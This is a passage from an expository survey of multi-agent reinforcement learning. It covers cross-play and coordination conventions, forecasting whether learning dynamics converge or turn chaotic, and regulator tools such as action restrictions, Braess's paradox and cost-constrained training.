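Newer tests are harder. In MARL-BattleGrounds, released in October 2026, teams of five agents with different abilities fight each other. IPPO with memory lost to all three scripted opponents after 40 million steps of training, but won 579 of 600 games against them after 250 million. No system solved any of the benchmark's eight endgame puzzles, and a human expert beat the winner of its first tournament. The only language model in the comparison was small, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform.

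### Conventions and cross-play

The learned agents in MARL-BattleGrounds also played poorly with partners they had not trained with. This usually happens because agents learn a convention that new partners don't follow. A convention is a pattern that works only if everyone follows it, like driving on the left.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the payoff, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which reduces the payoff by 5. The light works perfectly if both players take "on" to mean cat, or if both take it to mean dog. But if Alice and Bob come from teams with opposite conventions, they lose 10 every time. Strangers do best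 if Alice removes the wall, which guarantees them 5.

Cross-play is the test for this. The developer trains the same method S times with different random seeds, then pairs agents from different runs. If J(i, j) is the return when the first agent comes from run i and the second from run j, then

self-play score = (1/S) · Σ over i of J(i, i)

cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ over i ≠ j of J(i, j)

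A large gap between the two means the teams rely on arbitrary conventions. Auditors can pair pricing agents in the same way, though in that case a failure to cooperate with unfamiliar agents is good for customers.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) brings together results from two standard games. In Hanabi, a card game with a top score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. In Overcooked, cooks share a kitchen. The Overcooked figures below come from an Overcooked V2 layout that requires partners to agree on a convention while they play.

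| Game | Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | IPPO | 24.5 | 15.6 |
| Hanabi | IPPO with a large bonus for randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| Hanabi | Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| Overcooked V2 | Ordinary self-play training | 145 | −81 |
| Overcooked V2 | Other-Play | 121 | −3 |
| Overcooked V2 | Fictitious Co-Play | 35 | 6 |
| Overcooked V2 | Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

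Other-Play stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. The developer lists the game's symmetries, the ways to relabel it without changing anything that matters, and applies a random one to the partner in each training episode. The agents maximise the average of J(π_1, φ(π_2)) over the relabellings φ. In the cat and dog game, "on" and "off" are interchangeable, so the partner reads the light the wrong way round half the time. Signalling then earns (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average, so the agents learn to remove the wall instead. However, the developer must know the symmetries in advance. In the Overcooked layout, Other-Play raised the cross-play score only from −81 to −3.

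Independent developers would also write their own versions of the method, as well as using different seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters, using 22 implementations of Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative card game. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from others, so differences in code hardly mattered. But they had first discarded 11 implementations whose agents played badly even with their own training partners, so developers who agree on a method still need to check that their own version works.

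Off-belief learning also prevents private codes, by having each agent interpret its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy. This works well in Hanabi, but it needs a simulator and a lot of computation. A third remedy is to train an agent with many different partners, as Fictitious Co-Play does. This also takes a lot of computation, and nobody knows how to build a set of partners that represents every partner the agent will meet.

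Good cross-play between runs of one method is necessary but not sufficient for playing well with other partners. The IPPO agents with the randomness bonus scored 24.4 with each other, but only 11.6 with bots trained on human games and 4.4 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Hawili and colleagues recount a similar example from Overcooked, where agents trained by self-play used only one of the two pots, while humans used both. The agents did worse with humans than with each other.

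The strongest cross-play results in Overcooked V2 and Yokai now come from programs written by language models. Chirra and colleagues gave each model the rules of a game and two hours to write a policy, test it against itself and revise it. Programs by different models could also work together. The programs were weaker in Hanabi. When the models also had a written description of the human conventions, the weakest program scored 18.6 in self-play and the others scored about 20 to 22. With the same description, Claude Fable 5.1's program scored 20.3 when paired with a bot that follows those conventions, compared with 5.6 for the best earlier method. A neural network trained to imitate such a program while learning from self-play reached 24.3 in self-play and almost 22 with the bot. The models may have benefited from already knowing the games, although GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six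 Overcooked V2 layouts and still beat every earlier method on them.

Language models that choose their actions directly have done worse. Hayler and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each called its choice the usual or natural one. Newer models are not consistently better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving all the agents the same short statement of coordination principles led them to remove the wall consistently. The programs in Chirra and colleagues' study probably did better because the models could test and revise them, and removing that step made the programs' cross-play scores less reliable.

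### Choosing a training set-up

Garrido-Merchán advises developers to choose a method based on what the agents will be able to observe and share once deployed, regardless of what the simulator allows. What the agents can observe and share depends largely on who controls them.

| Who controls the agents | Reasonable starting point | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, who can direct all of them at run time | A central controller that chooses the joint action | Whether there are too many joint actions |
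| One operator, but each agent acts alone | MAPPO or IPPO; VDN or QMIX if actions are discrete | Whether a central planner does much better on a small version |
| One operator without a simulator | Independent learners, each with its own critic | Whether they have settled for a safe but poor equilibrium |
| Several developers who can agree in advance | Other-Play or a written convention | Cross-play between their actual agents |
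| Developers who cannot agree, or human partners | Existing human conventions and varied training partners | Tests with the partners the agents will meet |

In the first case, a coordination graph can make the search manageable by recording which agents' choices affect each other, and the rule-maker can add constraints to the graph. In the second and third cases, optimism is worth trying if failed coordination carries a large penalty and the partners' exploration causes most of the bad outcomes.

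A single operator can also have a cross-play problem. If a company updates its warehouse robots a few at a time, robots from two training runs will share the floor until the update is complete. The company should test the old and new versions together before starting the update.

A rule-maker who controls none of the agents can still publish a convention, and it needs little enforcement as long as the agents share a goal. A developer has to build the convention into the training of classical learners, but agents based on language models can read it for themselves. This makes publishing a convention an easy first step for governing groups of coding agents.

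## Forecasting whether learning will settle

Agents that share one goal usually settle, though possibly on a poor joint policy. Agents with different goals may keep changing their behaviour for as long as they learn. A rule-maker who approves a system based on a test needs to know which to expect, because the results soon go out of date if the behaviour is still changing.

### What a forecast can promise

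"Learning converges" can mean several things, and each supports a different kind of rule.

| Promise | What may still happen | A rule it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's last policy approaches a fixed one | The fixed policy may be bad for everyone | Test once, then approve |
| Play averaged over time approaches a fixed value | Play on any given day may be far from the average | A cap on yearly energy use |
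| Play stays near equilibrium most of the time | Occasional excursions, some of them long | A limit that tolerates rare breaches |
| Play never leaves a certain set | Anything inside the set | A ban on outcomes outside the set |

Even the first promise leaves single moves uncertain if the fixed policy is random, as in matching pennies (the entropy rate measures how uncertain).

### Matching pennies, round by round

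Suppose the loser in matching pennies pays the winner 1. The matcher, who wins if the coins match, plays heads with probability p, and the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. Both use a learning rule called multiplicative weights. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by e^(η × payoff), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

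The matcher expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. With η = 0.5, its odds of playing heads are therefore multiplied by e^(2q − 1) each round, and the mismatcher's by e^(1 − 2p). Start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. The matcher has no reason to change, because heads and tails both earn it 0. The mismatcher expects −0.2 from heads and 0.2 from tails, so its odds of heads fall from 1 to e^(−0.2) = 0.82, which makes q = 0.45. Repeating this gives:

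| Round | p | q | Distance from equilibrium (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The players' strategies spiral away from the equilibrium. After 14 rounds they have completed a full turn and are more than three times as far away as when they started. Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance by about √(1 + η²), where η is the learning rate. That factor is 1.12 here. With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance still grows, but only by about 0.5% a round. Play circles at a constant distance only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

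Over these 14 rounds p averages 0.50 and q averages 0.55, so an auditor who checked only these averages would conclude that the players were close to equilibrium, although the matcher now plays heads 84% of the time. Such a mismatch between averages and actual play is common. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results in which the average provably converges while play itself diverges, cycles or becomes chaotic.

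### Exploration as a brake

Smooth Q-learning is a version of Q-learning that explores in a regular way. Instead of always taking the action with the highest Q-value, the agent takes action i with probability

x_i = e^(Q_i/T) / Σ over j of e^(Q_j/T)

T is the exploration rate. A T close to 0 makes the agent almost always take the best-looking action, and a very large T makes it choose almost at random. In a game with one state, and with small learning steps, the probabilities then change according to

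(dx_i/dt) / x_i = [ r_i − Σ over j of x_j r_j ] − T · [ ln x_i − Σ over j of x_j ln x_j ]

Here r_i is the expected reward for action i, given what the other agents are doing. The first bracket makes an action more likely if it earns more than the agent's average. The second bracket is the exploration term. If an action becomes rare, ln x_i becomes very negative, and subtracting it pushes the action's probability back up. Without the second bracket, the equation is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model evolution.

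With small steps, this stops the circling in matching pennies for any positive T, because the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to e^(−Tt). With the large steps used in the table, play still spirals outwards unless T exceeds about 0.27. A result for small steps may therefore not hold for agents that learn quickly.

Exploration can also leave agents much worse off than at a Nash equilibrium, because play settles at a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent follows the formula for x_i given what the others do. In the stag hunt with T = 3, both hunters hunt stag about 44% of the time and earn an average of 2.70 each. They would get 3 each if they always hunted hare, and 4 if they always hunted stag.

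*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the most an agent could gain by deviating alone from such a point: T times the difference between ln x_i for its most likely action and the average of ln x_i. Each of these hunters could gain at most 0.30, by always hunting hare. That incentive is small, but each hunter earns 1.30 less than it could if the two coordinated, so a small incentive to deviate is no evidence of a good outcome.

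### Cycles and chaos

Circling is regular, so an observer could learn the pattern. Chaos is harder to forecast because two runs that start almost identically move apart exponentially fast. Suppose differences grow by a factor of e every 100 rounds. An initial error of one in a million then ruins the forecast after about 1,400 rounds, and measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only about 700 rounds.

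Even simple games can produce this. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, studied two players learning rock-paper-scissors. In the ordinary game, the players circle the equilibrium. Sato and colleagues changed the payoffs for ties. When the game stayed zero-sum (one player's gain always equalled the other's loss), learning became chaotic from some starting points and remained regular from others. When it was no longer zero-sum, they found chaotic transients, in which play looks chaotic for a time. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) notes that any bias in the ties, however slight, makes some paths chaotic. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, also found chaos in ordinary rock-paper-scissors when three agents each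 played the other two.

These games might be special cases, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tried to find out what is typical. They generated random two-player games with 50 actions per player and varied the correlation Γ between the players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 if the payoffs are unrelated. They also varied how quickly the players forgot past payoffs, relative to how strongly they reacted to them. This ratio plays the same role as T in smooth Q-learning, so a short memory helps learning settle in the same way that high exploration does.

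Learning settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. With long memory and unrelated payoffs, it usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most irregular runs, an action could be very likely for a short burst and then almost disappear, with a probability as low as 10^−72. Payoffs also fluctuated in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as prices do in financial markets. A system that is quiet during testing could therefore still become volatile after it is approved.

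Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method. They argue that an agent can predict a simple cycle by looking for similar moments in the past, but needs an unrealistic amount of data to do so when play varies in dozens of independent directions. The conjecture is plausible, but their simulations tested only one family of learning rules.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to more than two players. They calculated that, with unrelated payoffs and very many actions, learning reaches a single stable point only if the forgetting ratio exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where p is now the number of players. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the game, this threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten. Below it, games with opposed interests tend to produce chaos, while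 games with aligned interests tend to have several stable points, and the starting point decides which one the players reach. For pricing agents, the important question is how many starting points lead to high prices.

Simulations with two players and 50 actions matched the calculation well. With five players, computing limits allowed only four actions per player, and the match was rougher. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a long unsettled run does not prove that learning will never settle.

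Both studies drew their payoffs at random, but real games have more structure. In the public-goods fund, keeping one's unit pays better whatever the others do, so learners settle on defection whether there are four or four hundred. The results are best used as a default expectation when a game is complicated and the rule-maker knows little about it.

### How much exploration is enough

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved a guarantee that covers every game with finitely many agents and actions. Smooth Q-learning with small steps converges to a single point, from any start at which every action has some probability, if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

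T > δ · (N − 1)

N is the number of agents. The influence bound δ is the most that one agent can change another's payoff for a given action by switching its own action. In the stag hunt, a partner's switch changes the payoff for hunting stag from 4 to 1, so δ = 3 and T must exceed 3. At almost exactly that exploration rate, the hunters earned 2.70 each. The guarantee also requires a higher T than this game needs, since any T above 0.75 leaves only one point at which play can settle.

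The condition depends on the total influence of the other agents, because exploration has to outweigh the changes they cause together. If an agent plays the stag hunt with everyone and adds up its payoffs, each newcomer increases that total and tightens the condition, so T must exceed 27 in a group of ten and 297 in a group of a hundred. If the agent averages its payoffs instead, each partner's influence shrinks as the group grows, and the threshold stays at 3.

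Often an agent interacts with only a few others. For games in which each agent's payoff is the sum of separate games with its neighbours in a network, the 2024 paper by Hussain and colleagues replaces the condition with

T_k > δ_k · (number of neighbours of agent k)

On a ring, every agent has two neighbours, so the threshold for the stag hunt with added payoffs is 6 however many agents there are. The condition also applies to each agent separately, so in a star-shaped network only the agent in the middle has to explore heavily.

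In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) reached a similar conclusion for random competitive games. In their calculations and simulations, stability depended on the number of neighbours per agent, and adding agents did not reduce stability if that number stayed the same.

A rule-maker can use this, since a platform can often decide who deals with whom. However, the links that matter are those through which agents affect each other's payoffs. Boats fishing the same lake are all linked because each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others, so banning radio contact between crews would not remove any of these links. Dividing the lake into zones might remove some, if the fish stay in their zones.

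A rule-maker who controls the exploration rates can also start them high and lower them step by step. The 2024 paper gives a procedure for this that brings play closer to a Nash equilibrium while keeping it stable. The procedure needs a central authority that can set every agent's rate, so it suits a company with its own fleet better than a regulator.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

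Could a better learning rule settle in every game without so much exploration? Several theorems limit the possibilities, but each depends on particular assumptions.

*The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) summarises a 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that rational players cannot learn to predict each other's behaviour if they are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs, even when they repeat the game forever. In matching pennies, for example, a player who predicts the other correctly will choose heads or tails with certainty unless the two are exactly equal in value, and a player who chooses with certainty is easy to exploit. The theorem assumes that players respond optimally to their beliefs, so it does not directly apply to agents that explore or make mistakes.

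In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied "uncoupled" learning rules, which do not depend on the other agents' payoffs and include most practical learning rules. They constructed a game whose only equilibrium no such rule could reach. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) point out that this result also assumes an agent keeps track of only its current policy. After the 2003 result, an uncoupled rule that also anticipated future payoffs did reach the game's equilibrium.

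Milionis and colleagues found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which no learning rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, even when agents know everything about each other's payoffs. For some games with payoffs between 0 and 1, no rule converges even to approximate equilibria, where no agent could gain more than about 0.09 by deviating. The result still holds when the payoffs of these games change slightly.

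But the theorem covers only deterministic, memoryless rules, in which the current joint policy fully determines the next one. Milionis and colleagues mention a random rule that almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) add that the version for exact equilibria needs a very demanding definition of convergence and a "degenerate" game, with exact ties that almost any small change to the payoffs would break. With a weaker definition, a trivial rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it works in every game.

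That rule requires someone to find the equilibrium first, and no known method does this quickly in all games. A method that did would prove that P = PPAD, which computer scientists generally doubt. PPAD is a class of problems, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest in it. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that P would also equal PPAD if any learning rule always led agents to an equilibrium in every game and let them compute each step quickly. They proved similar results for two families of rules, but the general conjecture remains open.

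These theorems show that a developer who advertises a practical learning rule as convergent in every game is either relying on unstated assumptions or using "convergent" in a weak sense. They do not show that any particular group of agents will fail to settle.

### Games in which learning does settle

In a potential game, when any agent alone changes its action, a single function shared by all agents changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Each agent that improves its own payoff therefore also raises the function, and the group moves towards a peak. Any game with a shared reward is a potential game, with the reward as the function. There may be several peaks, though, and the climbing game shows that learners can stop at a poor one.

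A designer can check whether a game has a potential by tracing squares in its payoff table. In each square, two agents take turns switching actions until both are back where they started, and the designer adds up the mover's gain from each switch. The game has a potential if the gains around every square add up to 0. In the stag hunt, starting with both agents hunting stag, the gains are −1, 2, −2 and 1, which add up to 0. In matching pennies, starting with both showing heads, the gain from each of the four switches is −2, for a total of −8.

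Monotone games are the other important class. Let x and y be any two joint policies, and r_k(x) the list of agent k's expected rewards for each action when the others follow x. The game is monotone if

Σ over k of (x_k − y_k) · (r_k(x) − r_k(y)) ≤ 0

Roughly, when the agents shift towards certain actions, those actions become less rewarding on the whole, which discourages the agents from shifting further. In zero-sum games the sum is always 0, so the rewards on the whole neither discourage a further shift nor encourage it. This is why matching pennies is so delicate. Exploration makes the sum strictly negative in these games, and the proof of the condition T > δ(N − 1) shows that enough exploration does so in any game.

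Both classes have exceptions that matter in practice. The first is fast learning, which can lead to chaos even in a congestion game, a kind of potential game where agents choose between resources that get worse as more agents use them. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, inspired by a classic puzzle about a bar that people enjoy only if no more than 60% of them go. In the simplest version of their model, when everybody learns at a rate of 20, an attendance of 65% leads to 41% the next time, then 97%, then 2%. At rates below about 8.3, attendance that starts near 60% returns to 60%. Average attendance converged to the equilibrium even under chaos, but the population was worse off on average than at equilibrium.

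The second exception is noise. Many theorems assume that agents know their expected rewards exactly or that their learning rate shrinks to zero, but real agents receive noisy rewards and often use a constant learning rate so they can keep adapting. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that play does not converge in general under these conditions. The long-run behavior of play depends on how strongly the game's incentives push agents back toward equilibrium.

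They compared two simple zero-sum games in which players choose any number. In the first, a "strongly monotone" game, the pull toward equilibrium grows with the distance from it. With noise of size 0.1, play ends up about 0.1 away from equilibrium on average, and from a starting distance of 1 it takes at most 16 units of time on average to come within 0.2. Play repeatedly wanders off but always comes back. The second game, like matching pennies, has no pull. The squared distance grows by 0.02 per unit of time on average, and the expected time for play to get closer to equilibrium than it started is infinite. We can therefore promise that play will stay near equilibrium most of the time only in the first game. Exploration should also help with noise, since it creates a pull where there was none.

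### Smarter learners, and whether settling is worth it

Agents that anticipate their next payoffs can reach some equilibria that simpler learners miss. Suppose both players in matching pennies respond to a crude forecast of the next payoff, calculated as twice the latest payoff minus the one before. With the same learning rate of 0.5, the spiral turns inwards when play starts close to the equilibrium.

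Toonsi and Shamma proved a general version of this. If a finite game has an isolated equilibrium in which every agent gives every action some probability, some learning rules reach it from nearby starting points, and no agent needs to know the others' payoffs. They also proved that no rule works for all games, by describing pairs of games where any rule that settles at such an equilibrium in one fails to do so in the other. The games in a pair differ in who interacts with whom, so a rule that works in one network may fail when the platform rearranges the network.

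Convergence may not be desirable. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras gave a condition under which agents that never settle have a higher total payoff than they would at equilibrium, and in their experiments payoffs fell as exploration pushed the agents towards a stable point. But Bielawski and colleagues found that instability made everyone worse off in congestion games. The evidence supports no general rule, so a designer has to compare the payoffs in each case. If instability gives higher payoffs, the designer may prefer to limit how far strategies can move instead of forcing them to settle.

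### What preferences alone can predict

All these conditions require numerical payoffs, but a regulator may know only which outcomes each agent prefers, not by how much. For example, it may know that a seller would rather undercut a rival's price than match it.

A game can be drawn as a graph using only the agents' preferences. Each combination of actions is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if a single agent can make that move by changing its own action without becoming worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, all paths lead to mutual defection, and no arrow leaves it. The stag hunt has two points that no arrow leaves. In matching pennies, the four arrows form a loop.

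*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) shows that, for a broad family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights with small steps, if a region attracts play and keeps it there, no arrow in such a graph leads out of the set of action combinations in that region. A regulator can therefore use the graph to rule out many hoped-for outcomes without knowing any payoffs. In matching pennies, for instance, the arrows lead from any action combination to any other, so no smaller region can attract play and keep it there.

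The reverse is only partly true. If a set consists of all combinations of certain permitted actions for each agent, and no arrows lead out of it, then play that starts close enough will stay close and converge to the set. Sets of other shapes lack this guarantee. Abbadi and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which learning drifts away from a set that no arrow leaves. They also provide a test that guarantees stability for sets of any shape, but it requires knowing the payoffs.

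This also matters to developers who turn a ranking of outcomes into numerical rewards, because two sets of rewards can match the same ranking and still lead to different long-run behaviour.

### Checks before training

A designer can run most of these checks on a small payoff table, before paying for a full training run.

1. Choose the promise that the rule requires. If agents must never collide, a good average is useless, and there is no point in checking for one.
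2. Build the smallest table that preserves the conflict, and draw the preference arrows. If arrows lead out of the set of acceptable outcomes, change the rules before going any further.
3. Go round the squares. If they all add up to 0, slow learners should settle, and the remaining question is which peak they reach. If they don't, test whether the game is monotone.
4. Calculate δ and count each agent's neighbours. If the exploration that guarantees convergence would make the agents nearly random, look for ways to reduce their influence on each other.
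5. Simulate the learning rule with the learning rate, noise and number of agents planned for the real system. Use many starting points, and record the policies as well as the rewards.
6. Run pairs of simulations with the same random numbers and a difference of one in a million in one starting probability. If the runs in a pair keep separating, long-range forecasts of individual moves are hopeless, though averages may still be predictable.

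In the fifth check, the designer has to decide when a run counts as settled. Sanders and colleagues counted a run as settled if every probability varied by less than 1% within a block of 10,000 steps. They classified a run as chaotic if it hadn't settled after 500,000 steps, which could misclassify a slow run that would have settled later.

A small table leaves out hidden information and neural networks, among other things. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore analyse training runs. They treat the agents' parameters and the environment as one noisy system, look for fixed points, cycles and chaos in the recorded paths, and measure how these change with the training settings. The method requires some training, so it suits a pilot run better than a first check.

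If the checks can't assure the designer that learning will settle, the designer can still turn off learning when the agents are deployed. Their policies are then fixed, whether or not learning had converged, and test results remain valid until the next update or until the agents meet new partners.

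## Restricting actions and steering information

Learning agents can converge on an outcome that is bad for all of them. A rule-maker can sometimes prevent this without payments or fines by removing an option or changing what the agents know.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network that becomes slower when a road is added. Drivers travel from S to T through either A or B. Each route has one narrow link, whose delay equals the share of all drivers who use it, and one wide link, whose delay is always 1. The narrow links run from S to A and from B to T. If half the drivers take each route, everyone's delay is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and nobody gains by switching.

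Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time to travel, which lets a driver use both narrow links and skip both wide ones. A narrow link never takes longer than 1, so the shortcut route is never slower than either old route, and all the drivers end up taking it. Both narrow links then carry all the traffic, and everyone's delay is 1 + 1 = 2. No driver can shorten their trip by switching routes alone, because the old routes now take 2 as well. If the city closes the shortcut, everyone's delay returns to 1.5.

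The price of anarchy here is 2/1.5, or 4/3. Oesterle cites a proof that it can't exceed 4/3 for selfish routing when each link's delay increases linearly with its traffic, although it can be much higher when delays rise more steeply.

Closing any other single link would leave the delay at 2, so the rule-maker has to pick the right one, which can change with the traffic. Oesterle overlaid two such networks and found that closing one road cut the travel time from 17 to 15 for one group of drivers, but raised it from 25 to 26 when most of the traffic came from the other group. Closing a second road as well lowered the time for those drivers to 24.

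### Finding the right restriction

Oesterle adds a restriction step to the Markov game. At each time step, the rule-maker observes the state and gives every agent a set of allowed actions. Each agent then picks an action from its set. A digital platform can enforce this by rejecting forbidden messages.

A ban can remove a bad equilibrium only if it covers an action that some agent uses there. If no agent gains by switching when every action is available, none will gain when fewer are. For agents that each choose a single number, such as a quantity to produce, Oesterle builds a search on this fact:

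1. Allow every action, and compute the worst equilibrium.
2. For each action that agents use in that equilibrium, try banning a small interval around it.
3. Compute the worst equilibrium under each of these bans, and extend the bans in the same way until there is nothing left to ban.
4. Keep the restriction whose worst equilibrium is best.

The search finds the best restriction if the intervals are small enough and an equilibrium always exists. But it requires computing the equilibria, and therefore knowing the agents' payoffs. The number of restrictions to check can also grow exponentially, although it grew much more slowly in Oesterle's tests.

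One of those tests was a Cournot game, in which two sellers each choose how much to produce. In one version, the price is 120 minus their total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. At equilibrium each seller produces 36 and earns 36 × (48 − 12) = 1,296. If the rule-maker caps output at 27 each, the price rises to 66 and each seller earns 27 × (66 − 12) = 1,458, or 12.5% more than at equilibrium. A lighter restriction that bans only the quantities between 27 and 54 works just as well. If one seller produces 27, the other earns 1,458 whether it produces 27 or 54, so it gains nothing by switching.

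Oesterle counts this as a gain in social welfare, but the measure includes only the two sellers. They gain 324 between them, while the higher price reduces consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay) by 1,134. Because the search optimized only for the sellers, it produced a cartel run by the rule-maker, with a combined output of 54, exactly what a monopolist would choose.

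### Learning a restriction by trial and error

A rule-maker that doesn't know the agents' payoffs can learn which actions to ban. In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues treat the rule-maker as a reinforcement learner whose environment includes the agents. The rule-maker observes the state of the whole system and what each agent observes, but not the agents' goals or policies. It chooses which actions each agent may take, and its reward measures how well the system meets its objective. Agents that observe the same thing at the same moment get the same permissions.

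In Oesterle's experiments, restricting some of the agents' actions worked better than leaving them alone or dictating every action. The rule-maker saw the whole system but got a reward only when the entire group was coordinated, while the agents saw only their surroundings but got rewards that reflected local coordination. In the largest version of the task, unrestricted agents never succeeded, and neither did a rule-maker that chose every action. A rule-maker that could leave some choices open succeeded more than 15–20% of the time in four of ten runs, while banning about half of the actions. However, the agents' goals were closely aligned with the rule-maker's, so the result is little evidence of how well this would work with agents that want to get around the rules.

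A second experiment used a version of Braess's network. The rule-maker, which used Q-learning with a neural network, observed the current delays and chose which roads to close. Over 500,000 steps it learned to close the shortcut, and the average travel time fell from about 17 to about 15, the best possible for that network. The drivers followed a fixed rule of taking the currently fastest route. Drivers that learn would make the task harder, because the rule-maker would have to wait for them to adapt before it could tell whether a closure had worked.

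### Closures compared with tolls

A rule-maker can adjust a toll, but a ban, which works like an infinite fine, affects rich and poor drivers alike. Oesterle compared tolls with road closures on a random network of 59 junctions. Both cut the average travel time by about 3%. Under tolls, drivers who cared more about money had longer journeys, while under closures a driver's attitude to money made almost no difference. On a family of larger Braess networks, closures beat tolls by a few percentage points, and the tolls favoured different drivers depending on the network.

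The setup of the travel-time comparison favors closures. Oesterle picked the random network because closing one road was known to help there, and on the Braess networks the experimenters knew the best closures in advance. The fairness result is more convincing, since it follows from how tolls work. Oesterle also argues that tolls look much worse once drivers' payments count as a cost, but whoever collects the money can spend it or return it, so the payments are not a loss to society as delay is.

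Requiring equal treatment also limits what a ban can do. A rule-maker who wants 30% of cars on one road and 70% on another can't achieve this by allowing or banning a road for everyone. Oesterle suggests opening the first road to each car with a probability of 30%, which is fair on average but not on any given day.

### Limits on average cost

Often no single action is the problem. A delivery fleet may use too much energy although each trip is harmless. The constrained Markov game, with its limit d on expected cost, covers such cases. The agents should

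maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return of the joint policy π and J_C is its expected cost. The usual way to train for this is to turn the limit into a price λ on excess cost. The agents maximise the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

and after each round of training the developer updates the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d) )

Here η is the step size. While the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the agents weight cost more heavily. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls, so the agents don't give up more reward than they need to.

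Suppose a fleet can drive fast, for a return of 10 and a cost of 4, or carefully, for a return of 7 and a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 2. Driving fast is better as long as λ, the penalty per unit of cost, is below 1. But then the cost is 4, so λ rises past 1 and the fleet switches to careful driving. The cost is now 1, so λ falls, and the fleet switches back. The best solution within the limit is to drive fast a third of the time, which gives an average cost of 2 and an average return of 8.

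This solution obeys the limit, but every third run has a cost of 4, twice the limit. That 4 could also be an average, such as a cost of 100 on 4% of fast runs. The developer might also stop training while the fleet is driving fast. Real training adds sampling errors and approximations, so *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) warns that such methods don't guarantee that a trained policy will stay within the limit on every run. "Trained under a safety constraint" therefore describes how the developer trained the agents, and an auditor still has to measure how often they break the constraint.

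### Dividing a joint limit among agents

When a limit applies to the whole group, each agent needs a measure of how much of the cost it causes. If costs add up, as with energy, the developer can give each agent a budget, though an agent with little to do will leave part of its budget unused. If costs arise jointly, there may be no individual costs to budget. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents can together break a global limit even though each optimises its own Lagrangian.

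Zheng and colleagues studied three robots that push a package towards a goal. If the package is about to hit an obstacle, one robot should push it sideways while the other two keep going. Blaming all three equally makes them all change course and get stuck.

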